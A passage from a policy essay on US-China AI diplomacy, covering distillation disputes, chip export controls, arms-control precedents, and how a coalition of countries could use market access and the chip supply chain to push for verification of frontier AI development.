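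The accusation is some evidence that Chinese companies will ignore terms they dislike when violations are hard to detect. It is much weaker evidence about how Beijing would treat its own promises, since China never agreed to stop distillation. Washington would have a stronger complaint if the two governments had banned the practice and Chinese officials had then helped companies continue it.

Distillation also weakens the argument that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If that is right, Chinese developers depend partly on new American models to copy, so an American pause would slow them too. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several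 factors, in which case a pause would slow them less.

Export controls make China doubt American intentions in turn. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had not settled their disputes over chips. A Chinese official could easily see a proposal to count chips as a way to better enforce those controls. Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would not use the chip register for that purpose.

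China has also been slow to buy the chips it is allowed to have. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to develop its own suppliers, which he thought were many years behind. Lee attributes the slow buying to Chinese security officials, who fear dependence on American technology, while the leading AI companies want the computing power. If the security officials prevail, a growing share of China's chips will never appear in American sales records. A system to account for those chips would then need access to Chinese factories, so starting one soon would be easier.

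Both sides can cite the history of arms control. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

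This supports the American claim about promises nobody can check, but undermines it as an argument against every agreement. Doubts about promises also apply to the United States. In 2018 Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators could reasonably worry more that a new president would openly leave an agreement than that Washington would secretly cheat.

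The US and Chinese governments resumed talks in 2026 mostly because they feared hacking, by criminals or by each other. This weakens the opposing claim that neither would cheat because both fear losing control of AI, though Xi's remarks in Shenzhen and China's technical frameworks give that claim some support. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found experts who saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of theft. A shared fear of hackers gives both governments a reason to exchange warnings and improve their defences, but not to stop building stronger models, which they may want for defence.

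Specialists disagree about how ambitious the new dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants it to lead to agreements that put some limits on both countries' AI. The technology analyst Paul Triolo has suggested red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious. They want technical officials to share test methods and safeguards regularly, with neither side's actions depending on the other's. They would leave red lines until the two countries trust each other more.

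Their version is the most likely to survive, because a government loses little by describing how it tests for biological risks. Contact between experts could also give each side a better idea of what the other really fears, which matters a good deal in the assurance game. But if AI's abilities keep doubling every few months, an agreement that follows a few years of building confidence could come too late to help. The governments could reduce that problem by developing inspection methods during the talks, before deciding whether to use them.

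### What a coalition could do without them

The countries behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call have some power of their own, mainly as customers and as suppliers of equipment. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, writes that allies fear the superpowers will settle technology controls without consulting them. That fear gives them a reason to use their power.

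Market access is the easier tool, because most users of the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. A coalition could also cover models that a company never sells by attaching its conditions to the company instead of the product. A developer could then sell in Europe or Canada only if it also gave independent evaluators access to its strongest internal models.

The company might leave, and the coalition's hospitals and businesses would lose its products. Companies would be more likely to stay if many countries adopted the same condition, and if it required a few weeks of evaluation without making them reveal their models' secrets. The US government could also retaliate with tariffs. A condition on Chinese companies would have less effect, because many of them release open models that people can download anywhere.

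Using the chip supply chain to enforce inspections would be more forceful and more dangerous. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It relies on German optics, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals that chipmakers use. The Netherlands, Germany and Japan have each joined at least one of the two calls. Together they could in principle withhold machines, spare parts and materials from chipmakers whose customers refused inspection.

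The three countries are unlikely to impose an embargo. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go, and all three countries rely on the United States for defence. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which depends on American support even more. An embargo would also work slowly, because companies could keep using the chips they already own.

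The United States is organising suppliers as well. In November it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and when a journalist asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), China News Service reported. Members would find it hard to use the same supply chain against American companies.

The coalition could more realistically use this position to add features that help verification. Chipmakers could build in a secure way to report a chip's location or log its training runs, and the coalition could pay for the research and require the feature in chips its members buy. Replacing enough of the older chips would take years, but the United States and China would then have a tested system if they ever wanted one.

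In the game, a coalition can also make racing less attractive. If closing its markets cut the value of a lead from 10 to 5, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at an added risk of 0.5% instead of 1%. The coalition could also reduce the loss from falling behind by guaranteeing that a country which held back would still get the medical and scientific benefits. If that cut the loss from 30 to 15, restraint would be the best choice even against a rival that was racing once the added risk passed 1.5%, instead of 3%. China and many poorer countries already ask for access as a matter of fairness, and reducing the incentive to race is a safety reason to offer it.

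The landmine ban suggests that a coalition can change what other governments consider acceptable, but that its own members may abandon a rule when a neighbour that ignores it becomes a threat. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not, and the use and trade of mines fell sharply for years, even among some countries that stayed out. Then Russia used mines heavily in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty.

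Smaller countries have been more successful at helping rivals check each other. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on equipment that could confirm the presence of nuclear warhead material without revealing the weapon's secrets to inspectors. AI inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm what a company has trained without learning how to copy it. Britain and Norway agreed in November 2026 to work more closely on testing AI, and could include this problem in that work. The United States and China might both accept inspection equipment more readily from Norway than from each other.
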